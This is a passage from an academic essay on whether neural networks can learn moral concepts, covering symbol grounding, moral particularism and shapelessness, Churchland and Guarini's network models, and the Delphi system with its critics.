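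Suppose we shuffle a trained classifier's list of category names so that every name is attached to the wrong output. Output 1 now reads "truck" instead of "cat", output 2 reads "cat" instead of "dog", and so on. The classifier will mislabel nearly all the pictures it used to get right, but for any given picture the network still computes exactly the same numbers, from the first feature map to the final scores. Restoring the old list restores the accuracy without further training.

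The names come from the users, since nothing in the network makes output 1 mean the English word "cat". On Freeborn's account, the list is one of the bridge principles, so the system as a whole has lost its ability to predict what is in a picture, although the model inside it is unchanged. To that extent, the understanding he describes belongs to the network together with a human convention.

The arbitrariness of the names is no evidence that the hidden states lack content. Suppose a witness speaks through an interpreter who has mixed up the words for "brother" and "neighbour". The court will misunderstand what she says about them, but her thoughts about her brother are still about him. Likewise, a unit that responded to dogs before the shuffle still carries information about dogs, later layers still use it in the same way, and its training history is the same. Those were the conditions for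 representing dogs, and none of them depends on the names. We already know that the witness has thoughts, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that the unit has content.

The modular-addition network is a harder case, because its inputs are arbitrary too. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo a prime has the same structure as adding modulo one less than that prime. For example, modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3. If each number is relabelled with its power, the fact that 2 times 4 is 3 becomes the fact that 1 plus 2 is 3, and the multiplication table modulo 5 becomes the addition table modulo 4. A network trained on either table could therefore be said to add or to multiply, and nothing inside it would settle which. Searle's third premise looks correct in this case, because the network has found a structure, but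 people outside it determine whether that structure is about sums or products.

The image classifier is different because its inputs are pixel values, not arbitrary symbols. These values depend on light from cats and trucks, even after someone shuffles the names. If the classifier's hidden states have content, they probably owe it to this connection and to the training that shaped the network's response to these inputs. This gives some support to Harnad's proposal without requiring us to reject Searle's premise.

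But Harnad wanted symbols to mean something to the system itself, and the classifier's labels probably don't. People chose the photographs, attached the labels and decided what would count as an error. After the shuffle, almost every answer is wrong for the users, but this makes no difference to the network because it doesn't use its answers for anything. By contrast, a robot that had to find its own fuel would break down if it took in water instead. The difference between fuel and water would affect what the robot did next and whether it kept working, even if the words on its display were shuffled.

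## Whether moral concepts have a learnable pattern

A classifier can learn to apply the label "dog" even if it doesn't understand the label, because dogs look similar enough to each other and different enough from other things. But wrong acts such as forging a signature, leaving a child in a hot car and reading a friend's diary don't look alike, and they have no obvious property in common except that they are wrong. If nothing else unites such acts, a network that learns from examples may have no pattern to learn.

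### Shapelessness and particularism

Shapelessness is the thesis that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. Philosophers usually trace it to John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". McDowell started from supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. He pointed out that supervenience leaves open whether kind acts, for example, form a group that someone without the concept of kindness could recognise. We might list any number of kind acts in non-moral terms and still be unable to say, in those terms, why only these acts belong on the list. Someone who knew only the non-moral descriptions would then be unable to extend the list to new cases.

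Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but performing a painful spinal tap is not. "Causes pain" fits all four acts, and "involves kicking" fits only one. Little thinks we need the concept of cruelty itself to say what the cruel acts have in common.

Moral particularism is the view that morality does not rest on general principles, because a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. Its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as the view's forefather, because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main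 motivation for the view is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. A promise to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if you promised to help with a burglary.

Some particularists say there are no true moral principles. Others claim, more cautiously, that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, which are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes this second version as perhaps the strongest defensible one.

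Particularism, the view that there are no true moral principles, implies shapelessness, the view that right acts have no non-moral property in common. If they all shared one, such as maximising happiness, then "maximising happiness is right" would be a true principle. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) defends a particularism defined as shapelessness, but mentions that Dancy does not accept shapelessness as a full statement of his own view. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argues in the other direction, from shapelessness to particularism. Väyrynen doubts this, because several rough principles could each be true, other things being equal, even if the acts they cover had nothing in common.

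### The argument against learning

McDowell was arguing against a theory of moral language and was not concerned with machines, but his idea suggests an argument about them:

1. The things a moral term applies to share no non-moral pattern.
2. A network's input is non-moral, because it consists of pixel values or codes for words.
3. Except by luck, a network can classify new cases correctly only by using a pattern in its input.
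4. So no network can learn to apply a moral term correctly to new cases.

The strength of this argument depends on what "pattern" means. Suppose we describe acts by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act hurts someone and whether that person agreed to it, which gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, kinds of case. Suppose also that these features include everything relevant, so each kind of case has one correct verdict. Finally, suppose people have labelled 10,000 of these kinds "wrong" or "acceptable".

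If the verdicts follow no pattern at all, the labels tell us nothing about the other 1,038,576 kinds. For any one of these, exactly half of the possible ways of completing the list make it wrong. A network that memorised every label and guessed the rest would on average be right about

$$\frac{10{,}000+0.5\times 1{,}038{,}576}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.505$$

of all kinds of case. Ten times as many labels would raise this only to about 0.55.

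Now suppose that the verdict depends on just three of the features, in any way whatever. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three, and 256 ways to assign verdicts to their eight combinations, which makes at most 291,840 possible rules. Any two rules that differ at all disagree about at least an eighth of the kinds of case, so each randomly chosen labelled case has at least a one in eight chance of ruling out a given wrong rule. After 200 cases, the expected number of wrong rules that still fit is at most

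$$291{,}840\times\left(\tfrac78\right)^{200}\approx 0.0000007$$

The argument against learning clearly works in a world where moral concepts have no pattern, but people couldn't learn moral terms there either, and particularists don't think we live in such a world. According to Benedict Smith's paper *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy accepts that people learn from particular cases how to deal with other cases, and that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a property can have.

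Some patterns are easy to state but hard to learn. Suppose an act is wrong whenever an odd number of the 20 features are present. This principle has no exceptions, yet someone who knows 19 of the features still can't tell whether the act is wrong. Gradient descent has trouble with such rules because small changes to a network's weights bring hardly any improvement until the network has combined nearly all the features in the right way. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines whether difficulties of this general kind limit what a machine can learn about morality. Proving that moral terms have a pattern would therefore not prove that networks can learn it.

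### Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of cases and then apply it to new ones. They say the best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have learned to recognise, even if it is enormously complex.

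They begin with an example of how our moral verdicts change as we learn non-moral facts. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

A particularist might say that wrong acts are like games, which, according to Wittgenstein, have only overlapping resemblances. In Tsu's illustration, games 1 and 2 share feature $F_1$, games 2 and 3 share $F_2$, and games 3 and 4 share $F_3$. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four games still have the property of having $F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$. A learner could apply this property to a new game with $F_2$, so the reply is more than a trick. The games also share the property of being game 1, 2, 3 or 4, but that property covers only games already on the list.

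Tsu's defence of shapelessness includes Jay Garfield's objection that a common pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it. Hardly anyone has tried to state such a pattern for games. Image networks are good evidence against this objection. AlexNet learned to recognise many breeds of dog in new photographs, and nobody can state in a short formula what its examples of each breed have in common. Tsu says that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone could learn a pattern that nobody can put into words. Gradient descent is at least one way this can happen, though perhaps not the way it happens in people.

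Tsu's next two objections offer other explanations of how we apply concepts to new cases. Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples. The philosopher John Horty thinks we learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and their exceptions, such as penguins. Neither explanation requires a property that every bird has. But a network can learn how close something is to a typical example, and it can learn a default with its exceptions. If our moral concepts work either way, shapelessness might be true in Tsu's sense, but the argument against learning would fail.

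McDowell's own account is a greater problem for machine learning of moral concepts. It allows that the acts we call pious, for example, may be united by our shared interests and feelings instead of by something in the acts. Tsu describes an elderly Chinese man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common without seeing why anyone would call them acts of filial piety. Roberts likewise finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to imitate how insiders use a moral concept without engaging with their evaluations. A network seems to be such an outsider.

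However, if insiders respond to the same facts in the same way, a network might learn to predict their responses without sharing them. It might predict which jokes make people laugh, for instance, without finding anything funny. Cases unlike any in the training set are harder. Suppose a son has to decide whether to tell his parents about a diagnosis they would rather not hear. An insider can consider the point of honouring one's parents, but a network that has learned only to predict labels has to extrapolate from other cases.

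Researchers have since trained networks directly on large numbers of moral verdicts. Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, distinguishes "helping a friend" from "helping a friend spread fake news". This doesn't refute shapelessness, because the input of such a network already has moral content. A network trained on text learns from how competent speakers use words like "cruel" and "unfair", and McDowell's outsider doesn't have that evidence. The claim that a network's input is non-moral is therefore much more plausible for pixels than for words.

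### Similarity and supervenience

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from the principle that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts were a "mess" at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" to them so consistently. They point out that people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and that people who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. People who demand these explanations assume that cases that are similar in non-moral ways should get the same verdict unless there is a good reason for a difference.

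Tsu answers with the example of "jade", a word we apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. But a network could learn to recognise both minerals from examples of each, so "jade" is learnable even if its samples share no single nature.

Tsu's other answer is better. Two things are similar only by some measure, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not said which measure they mean. The earlier example of red and triangular shapes didn't specify a measure either, but training on the labels supplied one by adjusting how much each feature counted. Training on labelled moral cases could do the same. The resulting measure might still be wrong, however. For example, a network trained on too few kinds of case could group acts by whether they involve weapons.

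Väyrynen's criticism of the whole debate is the most damaging to the argument against learning. He distinguishes a weak claim, that the meaning of a moral term does not include any non-moral pattern, from a strong one, that no real non-moral similarity unites the things the term applies to. The weak claim does not rule out learning, because a network could find a pattern that is not part of the word's meaning. Only the strong claim could rule it out, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for that claim in the literature. Showing that the pattern is too complex for language would not establish the strong claim.

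He adds that many other terms may be as hard to define as moral ones. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" without using those terms or close equivalents, and the same may be true of "painful". Yet networks learn to recognise horses, at least as far as standard tests can measure, so the lack of such a definition does not prevent a network from learning a term. The argument therefore needs some other reason to think that moral terms are unlearnable.

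### Pleasure in a cruel act

Particularists often support their view with considerations that count in favour of some acts and against others. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. To see whether this prevents learning, consider pairs of acts that differ only in whether the agent enjoys them, where the task is to judge whether a given act is the better one of its pair. Let $p$ be 1 if the agent enjoys the act and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 otherwise.

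A linear classifier gives each feature a fixed weight and answers "yes" if $w_p\,p+w_c\,c+b$ is greater than zero. To answer correctly in all four cases, it would have to satisfy these conditions:

$$b\le 0,\qquad w_p+b>0,\qquad w_c+b>0,\qquad w_p+w_c+b\le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_p+w_c+2b>0$, and adding the other two gives $w_p+w_c+2b\le 0$. These cannot both be true, so no linear classifier can satisfy all four conditions. The weight for pleasure would have to be positive for ordinary acts and negative for cruel ones.

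A network with two hidden units can do it easily. Let the units compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\,p-c),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,c-p)$$

and let the network answer "yes" if their sum is greater than 0.5.

| Act | Better of the pair? | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not enjoyed | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, enjoyed | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cruel, not enjoyed | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cruel, enjoyed | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

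The same two units would still work if the description had 18 more features that made no difference. Each row of the table would then cover 262,144 kinds of case. A network could learn the rule from a small fraction of them, so context-dependence alone does not prevent learning.

It does not rule out principles either, since the table follows the exceptionless principle that enjoying an act makes it better if the act is not cruel and worse if it is. The claim that reasons change direction is logically independent of the claim that there are no exceptionless principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept the first and reject the second, while the philosophers Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz accept the second and reject the first.

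A particularist can fairly object that cruelty is not the only thing that reverses the value of pleasure. It may also be bad to enjoy a rival's funeral or a prize won by cheating, and the list may have no end. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes particularists as denying that we can say in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. But a network could do well even with infinitely many exceptions. Suppose a simple rule is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and the most common exception accounts for 10 per cent, the next for 5, the next for 2.5 and so on without end. A network that has learned the rule and the first five exceptions is wrong in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. This assumes that the later exceptions are rare, and mistakes in rare cases can do the most harm.

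The example also took cruelty as an input. A network that receives pixels has to detect cruelty first, so McDowell's question arises again for "cruel". Simon Kirchin, another philosopher whom Väyrynen quotes, imagines an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child. Refusing might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. Sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. More hidden units could represent these further conditions. The proof about two units does not show whether the larger network would generalise to conditions missing from the training examples, which would have to be tested by experiment.

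### Moral skill without stored rules

Some philosophers have welcomed neural networks as models of human moral knowledge. In 1998 Paul Churchland proposed that moral knowledge is a set of skills, which the brain stores in the strengths of its connections. He compared it to a network that learns to recognise faces. Training divides the possible patterns of activity in the network's middle layer into regions for faces and non-faces. It then divides the face region into male and female regions, each with spots for particular people. Churchland suggested that moral training similarly divides acts into morally significant and insignificant, the significant acts into bad and praiseworthy, and the bad acts into kinds such as lying and stealing. A prototype, or typical example of the kind, lies near the middle of each region.

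On this account, a case is morally ambiguous if it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. For instance, telling a friend about a trivial but hurtful remark is both honest and unkind. People who argue about such a case usually try to make each other notice certain similarities, rather than deduce a verdict from shared rules. In the abortion debate, one side compares an early fetus to a cluster of cells and the other compares it to a small person. Churchland also explained that moral education can go wrong when a child meets only a narrow range of examples and so acquires distorted categories, much as a network does.

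The account makes good sense of how people argue, but Churchland presented the map of moral categories as a conjecture. His evidence included a patient known as Boswell, whose illness had damaged brain areas that help to recognise faces and expressions. When doctors showed Boswell pictures of violent scenes, he missed the negative emotions in people's faces and invented innocent explanations. This suggests that recognising a wrong depends partly on ordinary perception, but it doesn't show that the brain stores moral prototypes.

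Churchland's later paper *Rules* gives three reasons to doubt that moral knowledge consists of rules. Many social animals know how to behave in their groups but cannot express any rule. Nobody can write down rules that would turn a reader into a skilled pianist or chess player. And a creature with a vast stock of rules could not find and apply the relevant ones quickly enough to act.

A principle could still describe people's moral verdicts, even though these are good reasons to doubt that people look them up in a stored list of sentences. The modular-addition network stored no sentence about rotations, yet a short formula accounted for nearly all of its behaviour. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) trained a network to predict people's choices in moral dilemmas and compared it with a simpler model that calculated with explicit principles. The study then identified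 what the dilemmas in which the network did much better had in common, and added six new features to the simpler model as principles. This raised the simpler model's accuracy to 77.1 per cent, nearly as high as the network's.

The researchers also tried giving the network the types of dilemma they had identified. This helped when there were few training examples but made no difference when there were many, which suggests that the network could learn the types from enough examples. People's choices in these dilemmas evidently have a pattern that both a network and a set of principles can capture. But all the dilemmas came from one collection, so the result does not show that the same principles would describe people's moral verdicts in general.

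An earlier paper, *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996), used research on neural networks to argue for a position between the extremes, that moral knowledge is general but is not usefully thought of as a set of exceptionless rules. In the same year Andy Clark, who shared much of Churchland's picture, argued that it gave language too small a role. Even if a moral expert's knowledge is too detailed to put into words, people need rough principles to guide them when they work out together what to do. For example, a doctor and a patient's family who disagree about treatment can discuss whether the patient would have agreed to it. Churchland largely accepted this in *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), a reply to a later essay by Clark. The reply describes moral thought as an interplay between wordless skills in the brain and the language and institutions around it.

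### Killing, letting die and changing one's mind

In 2006 Marcello Guarini published experiments that tested some of these ideas with a simple recurrent network, which takes in a description one item at a time and retains some information about earlier items. Each description was of a case in which one person killed another, for example in self-defence, or let another person die. The motives and consequences varied. Guarini trained the network to label cases "acceptable" or "unacceptable" without giving it any moral principles, and it then labelled many cases outside its training set plausibly.

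This seems to support particularism. Dancy had suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without relying on principles, and Guarini agreed that the network removed some of the worries about learning from cases alone. However, the experiment was small and its cases were very simple. Guarini had also chosen which facts to include in the descriptions, so the network did not have to find the morally relevant facts in a scene, which may be the hardest part of moral perception.

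He also doubted that moral reasoning consists only of classifying cases, because people sometimes decide that their earlier verdicts were mistaken. They can discover such mistakes by comparing contrast cases, which are alike except in one respect. For example, someone might accept letting a patient die but condemn killing a patient when the motive and consequences are the same. If she decides that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't justify the different verdicts, she has to change one of them. Guarini concluded that a machine probably can't question and revise its initial training in this way without using principles. He argued that a designer who builds a machine without this ability is assuming that its training was morally perfect.

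The principles Guarini had in mind need not settle a case by themselves. They can be contributory standards, which are claims only that a feature counts for or against an act, such as "killing someone counts against an act". In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini argues that these standards can express the respects in which cases are similar, if they are short and simple enough for people to survey. He also doubts that Dancy's particularism can adequately explain how similarity comes in degrees. Contributory standards later helped Guarini explain how a network had arranged moral cases in its hidden layer, even though nobody had programmed the standards in.

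A network can therefore behave in accordance with a standard without being able to question it. Suppose two training cases differ only in the victim's sex, and one is labelled "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable". Gradient descent will reduce the loss by making the network's answer depend on the victim's sex. A person who noticed the pair might object that the victim's sex is irrelevant and change one of the labels, but she would still have to decide which one. She could not settle this by training the network, because it could fit two "acceptable" labels just as well as two "unacceptable" ones.

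## What networks learn from moral verdicts

Gradient descent can fit either pair of labels because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the verdicts people gave. People often disagree about a case, so what the network learns depends on which prediction gives the lowest loss when their verdicts differ.

### The best prediction for a divided group

Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators call a case "acceptable" and the rest call it "wrong", and that the training set includes all their answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "acceptable". Its average loss, using the same negative logarithm as for pictures of dogs, is the cross-entropy

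$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/p+0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p=0.7$. The loss there is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $p=0.5$, 0.76 at $p=0.9$ and 1.39 at $p=0.99$. The loss is highest at $p=0.99$ because the network is nearly certain of "acceptable" even though 30 per cent said "wrong".

The same holds for any number of verdicts. If a share $q_k$ of the annotators choose verdict $k$ and the network gives it probability $p_k$, then

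$$-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k+\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every $p_k$ equals $q_k$. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of the labels.

An output of 0.7 does not show why annotators disagreed, and the loss is computed the same way whatever the reason. Given the sentence "he read her diary", some annotators may think of a jealous husband and others of a historian in an archive. They may agree completely about when it is wrong to read a diary and still give different labels. Others may disagree about when it is wrong, or may click carelessly to finish sooner.

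Researchers often keep only the majority verdict, which changes the target. If three annotators chosen at random vote on each case, "acceptable" wins with a probability of

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

Across many such cases the best output is now 0.784. With 101 voters it would be almost 1, which would express near certainty about a verdict that almost a third of people reject.

### Delphi and its textbook

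Delphi is the best-known network of this kind. It distinguishes helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news. Its developers first described it in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal account. The developers started with a transformer of 11 billion parameters, already trained on large amounts of text and on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements.

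Most of the examples pair a short description, such as "driving a friend to the airport", with a label of good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's nice". Another 478,000 are statements that the network must accept or reject. The researchers made many of these by automatically reversing a judgement, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appears as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

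The Norm Bank combines older collections, including ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built to test language models on justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In the deontology part, for instance, the model has to decide whether an excuse is reasonable. The only ETHICS examples in Delphi's training were short common-sense scenarios, which supplied about 21,000 judgements. Jiang and colleagues later trained Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five parts, and it did better on all five than similar networks without its moral training.

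The table shows how often Delphi's labels matched those in the Norm Bank for cases outside the training set, as Jiang and colleagues reported in the original paper. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Delphi (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5 | 66.1 |
| Accept or reject a moral statement | 98.0 | 50.0 |

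The researchers' headline figure, 92.8 per cent, is the share of Delphi's written answers that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible, averaged across descriptions (91.2) and statements (94.3). The original paper compares it with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, but that number is GPT-3's average score on the labels, so part of the gap comes from the change of measure. On the crowdworkers' ratings, GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent with 30 examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without any examples.

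Delphi's handling of context is more impressive than these averages. It rejected killing a bear, accepted it to save a child, and rejected it again when the aim was to please the child. The researchers wrote 259 situations in which they added or changed such details, and Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of them correctly, against 75.4 per cent for the better version of GPT-3. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, for example, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere.

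This ability depends on the training examples. A smaller network trained on bare actions, such as "ignoring", scored 87.1 per cent. Another, trained on a mixture that included detailed actions, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", scored 89.7 per cent with only a seventh as many examples. This is some evidence that a network can learn how the weight of a consideration changes from case to case, as particularists say it does, if people have labelled cases in which it changes.

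### When a new wording changes the verdict

Delphi's verdicts also changed when they should not have. According to Nautilus, it judged becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the public website easily got it to make racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal statements, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi had difficulty with unlawful acts, and they said that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

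The form of the loss helps to explain such failures. It is a sum over separate cases,

$$L=-\sum_{n}\ln p(j_n\mid s_n)$$

where $s_n$ is a description and $j_n$ the verdict on it. No term compares the network's answers to two descriptions of the same act. If only one wording occurs in the training set, a contradictory verdict on the other costs nothing. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding variants such as "ate pizza" beside "eating pizza", but nobody can list every way of describing an act.

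They also tested wording systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, or about 105, most often when the group was poor or came from a region in conflict. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2 per cent.

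Jiang and colleagues count every rejection as bias, but some rejections may have another explanation, because statements without "should" are ambiguous. A person who says that people in North Korea do not have the right to free speech may be complaining about North Korean law. A network trained on such remarks could reject the statement that they have this right but accept that they should have it. Errors on statements with "should" are harder to explain this way, because a person who says that homeless people should not have a right is not merely describing the law.

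As one remedy, the researchers asked annotators to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from visitors, many about race or gender. Retraining with these corrections roughly halved the errors on the rights statements, to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent.

The other remedy added explicit principles, which Guarini had argued a machine would need to revise its training. A program breaks a description such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Some of these verdicts conflict, because Delphi rates achieving a greater good positively and genocide negatively. The program then looks for the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest logical constraints, which in this case includes a verdict against the genocide. Accuracy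 rose by 3.7 per cent on questions designed to make Delphi err and fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. People supplied the rules and constraints, so this success does not show that a network can learn to be consistent from verdicts alone.

### Mimicking a population

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) base their main criticism of Delphi on its loss function. They argue that the most we can expect from training is a network whose outputs match a poll of the people who labelled the data, at the time they labelled it. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and most of the annotators whose backgrounds are known were white Americans. Delphi's answers reflect this, for example in calling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive.

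The poll also covered questions that were not about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible advice but hardly a moral criticism. Jiang and colleagues defend the collection's breadth by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence of including rules about pyjamas at parties, but it doesn't cover the allergy, which is neither a moral matter nor a convention.

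Talat and colleagues also deny that a system like Delphi can be purely descriptive, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, and issuing such judgements reinforces norms whatever the system's makers intend. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the critique, that this makes the diversity of the data a problem. A survey can report without contradiction that 70 per cent of people accept an act and 30 per cent condemn it, but an ethical system that both accepted and condemned the act would contradict itself. Averaging the answers doesn't settle which side has the better arguments.

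Jiang and colleagues reply that they built Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to prescribe moral truth. They published the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and they say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also argue that starting from many people's verdicts relies less on researchers' own values than choosing principles for a machine does. They base their approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgements, and the experiment with Gert's rules is a step towards such correction.

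The reply is a convincing account of training, but a less convincing account of the system people used. "Most American crowdworkers would accept this" is a description, but the website's answer was "It's okay", with no mention of crowdworkers. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi's predictions as a standard when they had it select the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories.

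Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the distinction precise. Predicting verdicts means estimating

$$P(j\mid q,\pi)$$

the probability that members of a population $\pi$ would give judgement $j$ on question $q$. Applying a moral norm means deriving a judgement from the principles of some moral theory and the relevant features of the case, with a valid justification. A system could do either without the other. It might predict exactly how many people would condemn a lie without being able to derive that verdict from any principle, or correctly derive a utilitarian verdict that most people reject.

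Kierans and colleagues point out that many tests measure only whether a model treats harm as important. Utilitarians and Kantians both treat harm as important, yet they disagree about whether one may harm one person to spare five others. None of the nine tests that Kierans and colleagues compare has everything they think is needed to assess the use of norms. In particular, they know of no general method for testing whether a system can find the morally relevant features of a new situation for itself.

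### Moral verdicts on pictures

Finding the relevant features is especially hard in pictures. The same training method works with both CNNs and transformers. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets, and In Turn Reflecting on Inappropriate Content?*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used CLIP to find offensive pictures in large collections, including ImageNet. Their training examples were photographs that people had rated as more or less moral. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only two vectors, which replaced the captions "offensive" and "not offensive". Each picture gets the label whose vector is closer to the one CLIP computes for the picture.

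In *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to judge pictures without using any moral labels on pictures. They turned sentences from ETHICS into lists of numbers with CLIP's text network and trained the classifier to predict each sentence's verdict from its list. Then they gave the classifier the lists that CLIP's image network produces for pictures. This can work because CLIP is trained to give a photograph of a burglary and a sentence about a burglary similar lists.

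However, the method depends on how well CLIP represents the scene, and early versions of CLIP were poor at handling word order. If "the man hits the boy" and "the boy hits the man" produce nearly the same list, a classifier that receives only the list cannot reliably tell the attacker from the victim.

An offensive picture is also different from a picture of a wrong act. A photograph of a massacre may be horrible to look at, although the photographer was right to take it. A photograph of two people signing a fraudulent contract looks like any other photograph of a meeting. A filter for offensive pictures should flag the first and pass the second, so its success is little evidence that it can recognise wrongdoing.

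Even a network that recognised everything in a picture would lack some of the facts that matter. Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs of someone cutting the lock off a bicycle. In 80 of them the owner has lost the key, in the other 20 the person is a thief, and nothing visible distinguishes the two. If $c$ stands for the hidden fact about ownership and $x$ for what is visible, the best output is

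$$P(\text{wrong}\mid x)=\sum_c P(\text{wrong}\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x)=1\times0.2+0\times0.8=0.2$$

A network that must choose one label does best by always answering "acceptable", and it will be wrong about all 20 thieves. More photographs of this kind or a better architecture cannot change that.

If the annotators see only the photographs, they too have to guess who owns the bicycle, perhaps from the person's clothes. A network could learn to predict their guesses almost perfectly and score well in a test, but it would be no better than they are at recognising theft. If it relied on clothes, it would be using an unfair shortcut.

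Pictures provide evidence about some hidden facts. Gloves, a ring and a referee suggest that two people hitting each other have agreed to fight. A surgical mask and a monitor suggest that the person with the knife means to help, though not that the patient consented to this particular operation. But some wrongs leave no visible trace. A photograph of a man on a beach cannot show that he promised to be at his sister's wedding that afternoon. A video would show more of what led up to an act, but probably not a promise made the previous year.

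Tests for models that handle both pictures and text can supply such facts in words. *MORALISE* (2025) uses 2,481 pairs of pictures and text, and records whether the moral violation in each pair is in the picture or the text. This is sensible because a single score could otherwise hide that a model handles text well but pictures badly. For example, a model may not need the picture if the text states that the man is stealing the bicycle.

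### Whether new verdicts depend on similar old ones

The best evidence about what networks learn from moral verdicts comes from language models, because text can state a promise or an intention outright. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that these models judge new cases correctly mainly when the training set contained similar ones. They call this difficulty a "pragmatic dilemma", which arises because morally similar cases may have descriptions with little in common. In their example, the dataset classes both kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed as subversion of authority.

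In one experiment they trained BERT, a small language model, to sort 7,500 cases into such categories, and compared this with sorting film reviews into positive and negative. BERT did about as well on new reviews as on those it was trained on. It did much worse on new moral cases, even where it had learned the training cases almost perfectly. Larger training sets brought little or no improvement.

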